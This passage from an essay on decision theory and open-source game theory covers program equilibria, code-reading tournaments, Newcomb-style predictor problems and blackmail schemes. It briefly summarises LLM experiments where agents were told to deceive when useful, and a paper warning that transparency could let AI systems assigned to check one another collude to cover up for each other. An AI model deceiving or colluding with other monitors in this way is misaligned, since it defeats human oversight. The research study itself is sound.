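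Suppose a rival submits a program that cooperates with probability c against Oesterheld's program and can't tell a simulation from the real game. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9c. With these payoffs, a player's expected payoff is 1, plus twice the probability that the other side cooperates, minus the probability that the player cooperates. The rival therefore gets 1 + 2(0.1 + 0.9c) − c = 1.2 + 0.8c. It does best by cooperating every time, which gives it 2, compared with 1.2 for defecting every time. A causal agent choosing a program to play against Oesterheld's would therefore submit one that always cooperates.

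Oesterheld's program does slightly worse than FairBot against DefectBot. It cooperates 10% of the time and gets nothing when it does, so it averages 0.9 instead of 1. Lowering the probability to 1% would reduce the loss, but the chain of simulations would then average 100 programs. If the probability were above one half, a rival would do better by defecting.

Players who choose different methods can still cooperate. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), Oesterheld's program and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. But in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that simulation-based programs can't reach every outcome available to programs that compare text, unless the players share a source of random numbers.

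### Tournaments and experiments

In practice, people writing programs that read each other's code have rarely managed anything as sophisticated as FairBot. The top three entries in the 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

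Filan took part in a later contest with short JavaScript programs and a time limit. Many programs cooperated if they found a line in their opponent's code that would mean cooperation on its own, but such a line is easy to fake. Each person could enter three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that he should have entered two programs that cooperated only with his third, and bet on the third.

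These contests are better evidence of how hard it is to read unfamiliar code than of whether commitments work. A causal agent has no reason to submit a conditional cooperator if its opponents can't recognise one.

Language models read code much better than those early programs did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code. Newer models would presumably do better. But predicting how a program treats a fixed opponent is easier than predicting how it treats a program that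 is reading it in return.

In a second experiment, the researchers had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, both agents wrote a program, the programs played ten rounds, and the agents could then read each other's code before writing the next one. The researchers ran every pairing ten times. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped.

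The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat. The agents still reacted to each other, and another model, used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of later programs as having no link to the opponent's previous one. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful types spread, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive agents could take over and remain stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

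It is hard to tell from this experiment how much readable code helps with commitment. The agents met repeatedly, so they had the usual incentives to build a good record, and tit for tat works without reading anyone's code. The drop in code-reading suggests that the agents responded mainly to those incentives.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* removes the repetition. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the recipient or takes everything. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English, and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both documents and worked out what the dictator's strategy implied. Each of nine strategies was paired as dictator with all nine, including itself, giving 81 decisions.

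Sharing lowers the dictator's score by 0.68 points and raises the recipient's by 3.43, because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A causal agent that considers each decision separately takes everything every time, because taking scores 0.68 more and the other decisions are already fixed. The strategy called Selfish does this, and it came last with 40.4 points because only the strategy that shares with everyone shared with it. Mirror, which shares with those who would share with it, won with 59.1 points. An agent that followed causal decision theory when choosing its document would prefer Mirror to Selfish in this field of strategies.

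Two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, so the result doesn't depend much on which model acts as judge. It does depend on the nine strategies, most of which were conditional cooperators, and on how the judge tends to resolve ambiguous cases. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, "share if they would share with me" is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking. Löb's theorem implies that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, but here mutual sharing depended on the model choosing it, which it did.

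*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* is the most systematic study, and it derives its results mathematically instead of running a tournament. Its main analysis covers eight programs, including DefectBot, CooperateBot, a few that simulate their opponents, and DupocBot, which is FairBot with a limit on proof length. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player loses 1. Computer-checked proofs establish how each pair plays, except in two match-ups that depend on the unsolved question about proof lengths.

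The equilibria fall into three separate groups. In the first, both players cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, they choose at random among three programs and average 1.5 each. In the third, both defect and get 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

The researchers then simulated populations that started with random mixtures of the eight programs, with the more successful programs becoming more common. All of the populations ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% when two more programs were added. These results are encouraging for a causal agent that can submit a program, though each population began with at least a few conditional cooperators for the others to meet.

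They also varied how much information each program had about its opponent, measured as the share of the program's initial uncertainty that the information removed. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that they were facing a program they would cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty, but at 48% full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty had to know exactly which program they faced before they would cooperate.

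The paper treats this cooperation as a danger. Its concern is AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work, where "cooperating" would mean covering up for each other. Making such systems more transparent to one another could then make them easier to corrupt.

### Equilibria that are bad for the causal agent

Program equilibrium makes good outcomes possible but doesn't guarantee them. If both players submit DefectBot, neither can gain by changing only their own program. A causal agent that is certain its opponent has submitted DefectBot has no reason to submit anything else, because no program can get a payoff above 1 against it.

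*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* argues that this case needn't worry us much. One of the conditional strategies in its pool always does at least as well as Selfish and sometimes does better, so an author who gives every strategy some chance of turning up would not submit Selfish. A little uncertainty therefore rules out universal selfishness in that pool, but a larger pool could contain strategies that reward selfishness.

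Readable code can also support lopsided agreements. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The players all submit the same program, which assigns each of them a part and punishes anyone who submits something else.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. Suppose a causal agent's opponent submits a program that defects against any program other than itself. If both players submit it, the causal agent cooperates every time and the opponent cooperates only 60% of the time, so the causal agent gets 1.2 on average and the opponent gets 2.4. If the causal agent submits anything else, it gets at most 1. Believing that its opponent has submitted this program, the causal agent submits it too. The opponent could reduce its own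 cooperation to 50%, at which point the causal agent would be no better off than if both defected.

A harsher punishment can make the causal agent accept worse terms. In the earlier game with a third move that costs each player $100, the agent can cooperate every time in equilibrium while its opponent always defects, leaving the agent with nothing and the opponent with $3. This can't happen in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent would rather defect and get $1.

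An opponent who can predict which program the causal agent will submit can exploit the agent. Suppose the opponent has read the agent's own code before either of them submits a program. The agent treats the opponent's program as fixed and submits whatever does best against it, so the opponent can submit a program that favors itself and expect the agent to go along. This is the Ultimatum Game with programs in place of offers. The causal agent can commit itself to people who will read its program, but choosing that program is itself an act that someone may have predicted.

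The agent could instead submit a program that cooperates only on equal terms. If its opponent is flexible, it gets 2. If its opponent has submitted the 60% program, both defect and it gets 1, which is 0.2 less than it would get by giving in. If its only alternative is to accept the lopsided deal, it should therefore insist on equal terms when it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the opponent is flexible. A program that accepts equal terms where possible and lopsided terms otherwise would seem to do better than either, but opponents who expect a causal agent to submit such a program have a strong reason to offer it only the lopsided terms.

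FairBot and PrudentBot don't solve this problem. They work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it has one obvious cooperative outcome. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several such outcomes, the natural versions of their programs leave the players with an unresolved bargaining problem. They expect more trouble with larger groups. Two programs that can read each other may easily agree to cooperate, but it is harder to see how three would agree on dividing a prize they receive only if a majority accepts the split.

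## Whether an agent can avoid being predicted

Most schemes that exploit a causal agent need someone who can forecast its choice. A causal theorist might therefore reply that a capable agent would stop being predictable, by tossing a coin, acting on whims that nobody can trace, or out-thinking whoever is studying it. This is harder than it sounds. The seller in Adversarial Offer can profit from predicting even slightly better than a coin toss, so the buyer is safe only if the seller's predictions are no better than chance.

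### Tossing a coin

Suppose the buyer has a coin whose result the seller can't predict. If she has filled one box and he lets the coin decide which to buy, he finds $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average.

But a causal agent has no reason to use the coin. Say he thinks B1 has a 60% chance of being full and B2 a 40% chance. After the $1 price, B1 is worth 80 cents to him and B2 is worth 20 cents. Tossing the coin is worth the average of the two, 50 cents, so he buys B1. An average can't exceed the larger of two numbers, so the coin is never worth more to him than the box he prefers, and it is worth as much only when he values the boxes equally. Even then, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, he could still obey the theory while breaking the tie some other way, such as by alphabetical order, which the seller can predict.

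Some causal agents might toss a coin whenever they are indifferent. The seller may not know how the coin will land, but an agent's decision to toss it could be as predictable as any other. If she expects a toss, she could leave both boxes empty and keep the agent's dollar whenever he buys a box this way.

However, he might not buy, because he can no longer be sure that at least one box holds money, which is what makes the original offer attractive. If he assigns probability r to her having foreseen a coin toss, the two boxes' chances of being full add up to at least 1 − r. The better box is therefore worth at least 1.5 × (1 − r) dollars to him, which is sure to exceed the price only if r is below a third. If r is 0.6, the better box may be worth only 60 cents to him, in which case he keeps his money.

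The seller does better by watching him. If she sees him toss a coin, she immediately empties both boxes. Tossing the coin now causes a loss, so the causal rule counts against it. She still fills the boxes according to her forecast of which one he will buy, so he knows that at least one contains money if he doesn't toss. He buys a box, as in the original offer, and loses 25 cents on average. Even if she catches only 10% of coin tosses, he values a toss between two equally promising boxes at 35 cents and picking one without tossing at 50 cents, so he doesn't toss.

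Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest raising the prize to make up for the buyer's suspicion that both boxes are empty. If r is 0.6, any prize above $5 makes at least one box look worth buying. But the seller then profits only if the box he buys is full less than one time in five, compared with one time in three for a $3 prize. To choose a large enough prize, she also has to know how suspicious he is.

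Neal thinks a rule against randomising in Newcomb's problem is as odd as a rule against using logarithms while deliberating. I think the comparison is too harsh. The probabilities an agent gives to its options are part of its behaviour, and a seller who loses money to agents that randomise has an obvious motive to discourage it.

### Indecision that works like a coin

Neal also argues that a causal agent may randomise without meaning to. His example is Ahmed's two-stage version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent also bets on whether the prediction was right. If the agent compares complete plans for both stages, whichever number of boxes it leans towards taking starts to look worse than the other.

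Neal imagines a screen that shows "1" or "2", a button that switches between them, and a hidden timer that makes the current number final. The agent keeps pressing the button, so its choice depends on exactly when it last pressed, which may depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal thinks that only a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts could predict the result with even 80% accuracy. If so, banning randomisation amounts to banning causal reasoning. He suggests that Adversarial Offer might be impossible to set up for the same reason, but doesn't work this out.

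This may be right about some people, but trying to be unpredictable often fails. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any pattern in a player's moves, and people fall into patterns anyway. By October 2020, the online program had won 61% more rounds than it lost. If a third of the rounds were ties, it won about 41% and lost about 26%. This is modest evidence, because the record is the site's own and six years old, the program could learn from earlier moves, and the players had little reason to try hard. A seller who gets one chance to predict one buyer has a harder job.

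It also matters which kind of randomness the predictor can see through. Ahmed adds a coin to the story of Death waiting in Aleppo or Damascus. For a small fee, you can let an unpredictable toss choose your city. If you think Death is equally likely to be in either, a causal calculation gives you a 50% chance of surviving with or without the coin, so you won't pay. Schwarz replies in *Dicing with death* that this is a mistake only on some assumptions about Death's powers. If survival is worth 10, death 0 and the fee d, the average results seem to be these:

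| What Death can foresee | Causal agent, undecided | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The evidential agent does better only when Death can foresee how indecision ends but not how the coin lands. Schwarz argues that causal decision theory doesn't recommend staying undecided in that case, because an undecided agent is sure to die and any definite choice looks better. Using the coin isn't stable either. Suppose you had to give up both arms to use it. If you were confident that you would do so, you would think Death couldn't predict where the coin would send you, so walking straight to Aleppo would give you the same chance of survival and let you keep your arms. Schwarz concludes that no option is stable, which he admits is a little awkward.

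If a program has a hardware source of randomness, someone who has read its code can work out how its indecision will end, but not what the hardware will produce. So the case that Schwarz finds awkward is normal for an agent whose code others can read.

### When the seller has the code

People can surprise themselves with a choice without flipping a coin. In Neal's example, a person adds up the digits of a phone number and takes one box if the total is even. But anyone else who knows the number and the rule can do the same sum and predict the choice.

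Programs that generate "random" numbers usually turn a starting number, called a seed, into a sequence that looks patternless, and anyone with the code and the seed can reproduce it. Making a deterministic program cleverer doesn't prevent this, because the reader can run whatever rule it uses. To be unpredictable, the program needs something the reader lacks, such as a secret seed or noise from a physical device. The agent must also choose to use that randomness, and a causal decision theory agent has no reason to once the predictor has filled the boxes.

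A defender of causal decision theory could say that following it requires being unpredictable, so an agent the seller can predict isn't following it. Oesterheld and Conitzer object that a deterministic program with known code could then never follow the theory, whatever it calculated. The defence therefore works only if we accept that the theory has no advice for such programs.

Neal agrees that a predictor could predict an AI's choice by running a copy in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine. People are much harder to copy, since quantum physics rules out making a perfect copy of someone's state without disturbing it. Neal guesses that a good approximation is possible in principle, but that for some people the copy would quite often choose differently.

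### An agent that may be the simulation

An agent that might be the predictor's copy has a causal reason to take one box. Neal makes this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), as does the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Aaronson calls the task of predicting you "you-complete", meaning that predicting you reliably would require a simulation detailed enough to count as another you.

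The earlier example gave the agent even odds of being the copy, but much lower odds are enough. If c is the probability it gives to being the simulation, and it cares only about the real agent's money, one-boxing is better by

$1,000,000 × c − $1,000 × (1 − c),

which is positive whenever c is above 1/1,001, or roughly 0.1%. At c = 1%, one-boxing is already $9,010 better. Nothing in this calculation goes backwards in time. The simulation chooses first, the predictor fills the box, and the real agent chooses afterwards.

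A predictor can give a causal decision theory agent reason to take one box without simulating it every time. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a predictor who tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and runs a copy of the agent on tails, which makes her right 75% of the time. The agent's probability of being the copy is a quarter on the halfer answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem and a third on the thirder answer. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff on both, by about $249,000 and $333,000 respectively. By the halfers' method, an agent that doesn't know how the predictor works should take one box if it thinks there is more than about a 0.2% chance that the predictor runs a copy.

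These thresholds depend on the prizes, as does the accuracy a predictor needs. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, c would have to be above 1/11, or about 9%.

The argument also needs the simulation to care about the real agent. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online essay that defends the argument, acknowledges that it may fail here. If a simulation cares only about itself, nothing it does affects its own fate, so a selfish agent should decide as though it were real and take both boxes. Neal finds such selfishness bizarre in a being that has almost exactly the real person's thoughts and can't tell which of the two it is. This problem doesn't arise if the agent wants the money for something outside itself. A simulation of someone who plans to give the million to charity wants the charity to get it just as much as the original does. The same would be true of a program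 built to raise money for a particular hospital.

Even if a simulated buyer would care about the real buyer's earnings, the simulation argument doesn't resolve Adversarial Offer. Suppose the seller runs a copy of the buyer, who gives himself an even chance of being that copy and expects the other version of himself to decline. If he is real, both boxes are full and buying one earns $2. If he is the copy, his choice makes no difference, because the real buyer won't buy anything. Buying is therefore worth $1 on average and declining is worth nothing. If he expects the other version to buy B1, he prefers B2, and vice versa. A deterministic buyer therefore has no stable choice, the same problem he has without the simulation argument.

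### Forecasts that don't use a copy

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator, because an agent could defeat the prediction by basing its choice on any internal process the predictor had failed to model. But this shows that the predictor needs a simulation only if the agent is trying to defeat her. An ordinary causal agent in Newcomb's problem isn't trying to do this. Anyone who knows that it reasons causally, and that it doesn't expect to be a simulation, can infer that it will take both boxes.

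A predictor doesn't create a copy of the agent if it uses statistics about similar people or proves from the agent's code what the agent will do. A rough model of the agent may be too simple to have any thoughts, or so crude that a being inside it would notice something was wrong. In the second case, Neal says, the simulated agent should take one box and the real agent should take both, so the predictor would not be very accurate. Someone who wants to exploit causal agents can choose one of these methods and tell them so.

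*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* tries to extend the argument by treating some forecasts as if they came from copies. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory, so she makes her choice twice. Each time, her chance of cooperating rises with Dorothea's, by a formula that also describes someone who runs three copies of Dorothea and follows the majority five times out of six. Three copies for each of the two choices makes six imaginary copies and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

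The mathematics works, but the copies are only a way of representing the formula. A causal theorist who thinks Theodora merely resembles her sister Dorothea has little reason to tell Dorothea that she is probably a simulation in Theodora's head.

### Neal's answer to Newcomb's problem

In an August 2026 analysis, Neal argues that the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. If she sorts people into categories and looks up what most people in each category have done, you should take both boxes. If she simulates your thoughts, and you care about what happens to the real you, you should usually take only one. Neal argues that causal decision theory gives the right answer in both cases, and that one-boxing appeals to people because they imagine a near-perfect predictor without asking how she makes her predictions.

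He defends two-boxing against a predictor who uses categories by describing an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most adults in Toronto would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. You know that 80% of them would choose the same way, but not which way. If you think you are a typical Torontonian, your choice is good evidence about the majority, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. Yet everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one, and the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply.

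Neal thinks the ordinary Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who relies on categories of people, has the same structure but messier causes. In his example, a town has Norwegian and Italian families who differ in what they eat, which books they've read and which church they attend. A predictor might be right 80% of the time by using library records or bowling scores. You wouldn't know why your choice tended to match her forecast, but on any explanation you could think of, taking both boxes would get you $1,000 more.

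He sees a dilemma for functional decision theory. Its followers end up no richer than causal agents if they take both boxes against this predictor, but to take only one they have to suppose that their decision determines what other people chose in the past, which he calls an extravagant hypothetical.

Neal finds that randomising can help slightly when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. If the predictor runs three simulations, each randomising separately, and predicts the choice that most of them make, the agent's best policy is to take one box about 99.98% of the time. A single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the majority, and the real agent sometimes collects the extra $1,000. The average gain over always taking one box is eight cents.

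The impersonal case is strong for forecasts that would stay the same if you changed your mind, but weaker for readable programs. Neal limits his conclusions to human beings and says it isn't clear that an AI should choose in the same way, partly because nobody knows whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one. His claim that near-perfect accuracy requires a simulation also depends on how variable human thoughts are. Someone can predict a short program perfectly by reading it, without using statistics or creating anything that thinks. Neal's argument for taking one box doesn't cover that case, so a causal program would take both boxes and leave with $1,000.

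### An agent that can predict its predictor

So far we have assumed that the predictor can compute at least as well as the agent. A much faster agent could work out what the predictor had predicted and use that to choose. This is a complete defence in Adversarial Offer, where the buyer works out which box the seller filled, buys it and makes $2. But the buyer and seller can't both predict correctly, since she is trying to forecast a choice that he will base on her forecast.

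In Newcomb's problem, extra computing power can hurt an agent that would otherwise take one box. Once the agent has worked out what the opaque box contains, it may see no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, and a predictor who foresees this leaves the opaque box empty.

The online post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* proves results for two cases, both involving a logical agent that chooses by searching for proofs. The agent looks first for a proof that one of its options leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof of $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in turn, and takes the option in the first proof it finds. The predictor also searches for proofs, and fills the box only if she proves that the agent will take one box. The cases differ in whether the agent or the predictor has the stronger axioms. Set theory is stronger than ordinary arithmetic, and can prove that whatever arithmetic proves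 about such programs is true.

In one case, the agent uses set theory but considers only proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor searches through all the proofs of arithmetic. The agent can't follow her whole search, but it can prove that she will be right, and therefore that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It finds no proof of a better outcome, so it takes one box and gets the money.

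In the other case, the predictor has the stronger axioms and a limited search, and the agent has the weaker axioms and an unlimited search. The agent can follow the predictor's search to the end and see whether she filled the box. If she did, it can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and if she didn't, that taking both leads to $1,000, so it takes both either way. She proves this in advance and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000 despite having more computing power.

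A commenter notes that this agent can't determine from its axioms whether the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. A causal agent that ignored the possibility that it was a simulation would take both in either case, so it gains nothing in Newcomb's problem by out-computing the predictor, though a logical agent can lose its advantage by doing so.

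A predictor might also announce her forecast. If the seller tells the buyer she expects him to choose B1, he buys B2 and proves her wrong, so she has to keep her forecast secret to stay accurate. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a predictor can sometimes control an agent by choosing what to tell it. Suppose an agent wants to meet some friends, and they will go to whichever of two cafés the predictor names. The agent will then go to whichever café she says she expects it to choose. Either forecast would come true if she announced it, so she decides where the agent goes by choosing which one to announce.

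## Whether rival decision theories are harder to exploit

A causal agent can't reliably hide from a predictor, so it might do better to follow a different decision theory. Evidential and logical agents both turn down Adversarial Offer, but other schemes can work on them, including one that never works on a causal agent.

### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein call this scheme Evidential Blackmail. An AI system has invested in a company, and there are rumours about the company's chief executive. The system thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force him to resign and cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the system's source code, which lets him predict its choices perfectly, and he has found out whether the scandal is real. He sends the system a message asking for $100 million in only two situations:

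- There is no scandal, and he predicts that the system will pay.
- There is a scandal, and he predicts that the system will refuse.

The message explains all this, but not which situation the system is in.

An evidential agent compares what it would learn from each choice. If it pays, it learns that there is no scandal and loses only the $100 million. If it refuses, it learns that there is a scandal and loses $150 million, so it pays. A causal agent reasons that the scandal has either happened or not, and that paying would cost an extra $100 million in both cases, so it refuses.

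| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if asked | $100 million | $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuses if asked | $0 | $150 million | $0.6 million |

The evidential agent loses $99.6 million more on average than the causal agent, and all of that money goes to the researcher. He earns nothing from the causal agent, which hears from him only when there is a scandal. A logical agent also refuses to pay, because it compares the two policies in the table.

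Among systems that get the message, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million. An evidentialist could cite these figures in defense of paying, but they leave out all the systems that never got a message because they would have refused. When those systems are counted, evidential agents end up poorer than causal agents, so the objection that evidentialists usually raise against causal decision theory, that its followers end up poorer, applies here to their own theory.

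The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that evidential agents who know enough about their own inclinations usually won't chase good news in this way. Soares and Fallenstein offer their case as an exception because the researcher has predicted the system's final decision, which the system may not yet know even when it notices that it is leaning towards paying.

At these stakes, an evidential agent pays only if the researcher is right more than about 99.8% of the time. Suppose he is right 99% of the time. Scandals are so rare that most of the messages he sends to systems that refuse are mistakes, and only about 28% of the refusing systems that receive one have a scandal. Refusing then costs the agent about $43 million on average, which is less than the payment he demands, so it refuses.

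The sender can be much less accurate if the demand is smaller. In Arbital's version, the sender writes to ask for $1,000 from a landlord who fears $1,000,000 of termite damage. If 1% of such buildings have termites, an evidential landlord will pay a sender whose predictions are right a little over 51% of the time. The seller in Adversarial Offer needs similar accuracy, but the sender must also know whether there are termites and have a reputation for honesty.

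If an evidential agent thought about such messages in advance, it would bind itself to refuse them. It would also accept the free patch in Retro Blackmail, because accepting is good evidence that the researcher read the old code and concluded that the agent would later refuse. A causal agent declines the patch. An evidential agent can therefore repair itself more thoroughly than a causal agent can, if it does so before it gets the bad news.

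### When the agent can see the money

The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, which Arbital credits to Gary Drescher, shows why the timing matters. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about whether the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw that both boxes were full.

An evidential agent that sees the million takes both boxes and concludes that the predictor made a mistake. The predictor usually foresees this choice and leaves out the million, so evidential agents average $11,000, the same as causal agents. A functional agent leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million and takes it when the other box is empty, for an average of $990,010.

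With an opaque box, the evidential agent would have averaged $990,000. Beforehand, it would pay up to $979,000 to play the opaque version instead of the transparent one, so anyone who controls whether it sees inside could charge it to cover the box. A causal agent would pay nothing, because it averages $11,000 in both versions.

### Conitzer's Dutch book

The researcher in Evidential Blackmail knows something that the agent doesn't. The bookmaker in Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) can exploit the agent while knowing only what the agent knows and making no predictions.

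Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book for the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Before the experiment, she can pay 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can pay 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If she always thinks heads has a probability of one half, each bet looks fair to her. But if she accepts them all, she loses 5 however the coin lands. On heads she wins 10 and loses 15, and on tails she wins 15 and loses 20.

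This works if Beauty reasons causally. If she reasons evidentially, she expects to make the same choice every time she wakes, so she declines the second bet because she would lose 20 on it if the coin lands tails. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends a credence of one half in heads, argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for this problem.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs had gone further and proved that no Dutch book can exploit evidential agents who answer one half. Conitzer points out that her proof assumes Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. In his variant, she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday in rooms of different colours, and on Tuesday she still has no memory of the earlier waking. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

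The first bet, offered before the experiment, costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. The second bet, offered whenever she wakes in a white or black room, costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room isn't grey. Her net results if she accepts every bet are:

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
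| Second bet on Monday | −24 | 9 | 9 | −24 |
| Second bet on Tuesday | not offered | 9 | 9 | not offered |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

She accepts the first bet under either theory, since it gains her 1 on average. If she then wakes in a white room, there are three equally likely possibilities: it is Monday with a grey room to come, Monday with a black room to come, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders should agree on these probabilities, because she wakes twice whatever happens.

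If she reasons causally, she sees a two-thirds chance of winning 9 on the second bet and a one-third chance of losing 24. The bet loses 2 on average, so she declines. If she reasons evidentially, accepting in the white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in the black room, where she faces the same choice. She therefore sees a two-thirds chance of winning 18 and a one-third chance of losing 24, an average gain of 4. She accepts, does the same in the black room, and is certain to lose 2.

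Conitzer traces the agent's mistake to a biased sample. Accepting the bet in a black room loses money only when a grey room follows, and she has already ruled out that case by seeing a white room. She therefore counts the gains from accepting in black rooms but not the losses. Before the experiment, she would have seen that a policy of accepting the second bet loses 3 on average, so an updateless agent would decline it.

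An evidentialist would find it hard to deny that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Similar reasoning leads evidential agents to cooperate with a twin who isn't quite identical to them. But causal agents can also be Dutch-booked in the Sleeping Beauty problem, so neither theory is clearly safer there.

### If an algorithm gave a different answer

Logical agents avoid all three losses, but their theory still has no general method for working out what would follow if their algorithm gave a different output.

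Arbital describes two partial methods. Timeless decision theory adds logical facts to an ordinary causal graph, so that the algorithm's output appears once and influences both the agent's act and the prediction. It has no general procedure for drawing the graph, and it may be unable to represent anything more complicated than one program running in two places. Proof-based decision theory assumes that the algorithm gives a certain output and looks for what it can prove from that assumption, which sometimes gives strange results.

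In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that more work will easily fill the gap. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction and stop. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If functional agents reasoned this way, they would conclude that if their algorithm took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

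Schwarz also asks how much else the agent should change when it imagines its algorithm giving a different answer. If the algorithm actually gives one answer in Newcomb's problem and another in a blackmail case, should the agent hold the second answer fixed while it imagines changing the first? If it doesn't, it might do something in one problem because of the benefits of doing something else in the other. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice, which involves nothing impossible, and he doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this.

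Arbital answers that every decision theory has to imagine things that don't happen. Nobody can compare what an agent imagines with a real world in which it chose differently, so the agent may use whichever rule for imagining works best, provided the rule is consistent. Someone who imagines that 91 is prime should imagine it being prime everywhere. Likewise, if 900 voters decide by nearly the same algorithm as you, and you imagine that algorithm producing the decision to stay at home, you should imagine them staying at home too.

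Arbital adds that causal agents get some of their forecasts wrong. If a causal agent knows that two-thirds of people take one box but hasn't yet worked out its own decision, it expects to get about $668,000 by taking both boxes. It then takes both and usually gets $1,000. This criticism doesn't apply to a causal agent that knows how it reasons, because its forecast is right on average.

Other people can exploit a logical agent if it can't tell whose forecasts depend on its algorithm. Suppose the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail barely looked at the code and would have released the virus regardless of how the agent would respond. An agent that wrongly thinks he predicted its decision will refuse to pay and lose $150 million, when paying would have cost it $100 million. If the researcher did read the code and predict its decision, but the agent thinks he didn't, it will pay him, as a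 causal agent would.

### Choosing an option known to be worse

Schwarz also objects that functional agents knowingly harm themselves, as when they refuse to pay the blackmailer $1, or take a million they can already see but leave the $1,000 next to it.

In 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill gave a more extreme example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one, and would have left it out if she had expected you to take the left. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Even though you can see the bomb, under functional decision theory you should still take the left box, because a policy of taking it almost never leads to any loss, whereas a policy of taking the right one costs $100.

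A commenter on Schwarz's post defends functional decision theory against this kind of objection. If the predictor never makes mistakes, the commenter argues, a functional agent can't face such a situation. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the agent faces it so rarely that it still does better overall. Schwarz replies that he meant predictors who make mistakes, so the situations are possible. He prefers to compare how well each theory does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, rather than average across a population. By that test, selfish causal agents generally do better, though he admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

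Another defender argues that the person in the blackmail case can't assume she is real, because if she refuses, she is probably the hypothetical victim whose reaction the blackmailer considered before deciding to leave the real victim alone. Schwarz says he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

The population average better predicts who will get exploited, because blackmailers choose targets by how much they expect to earn. It doesn't follow that refusing is rational for someone they have targeted by mistake.

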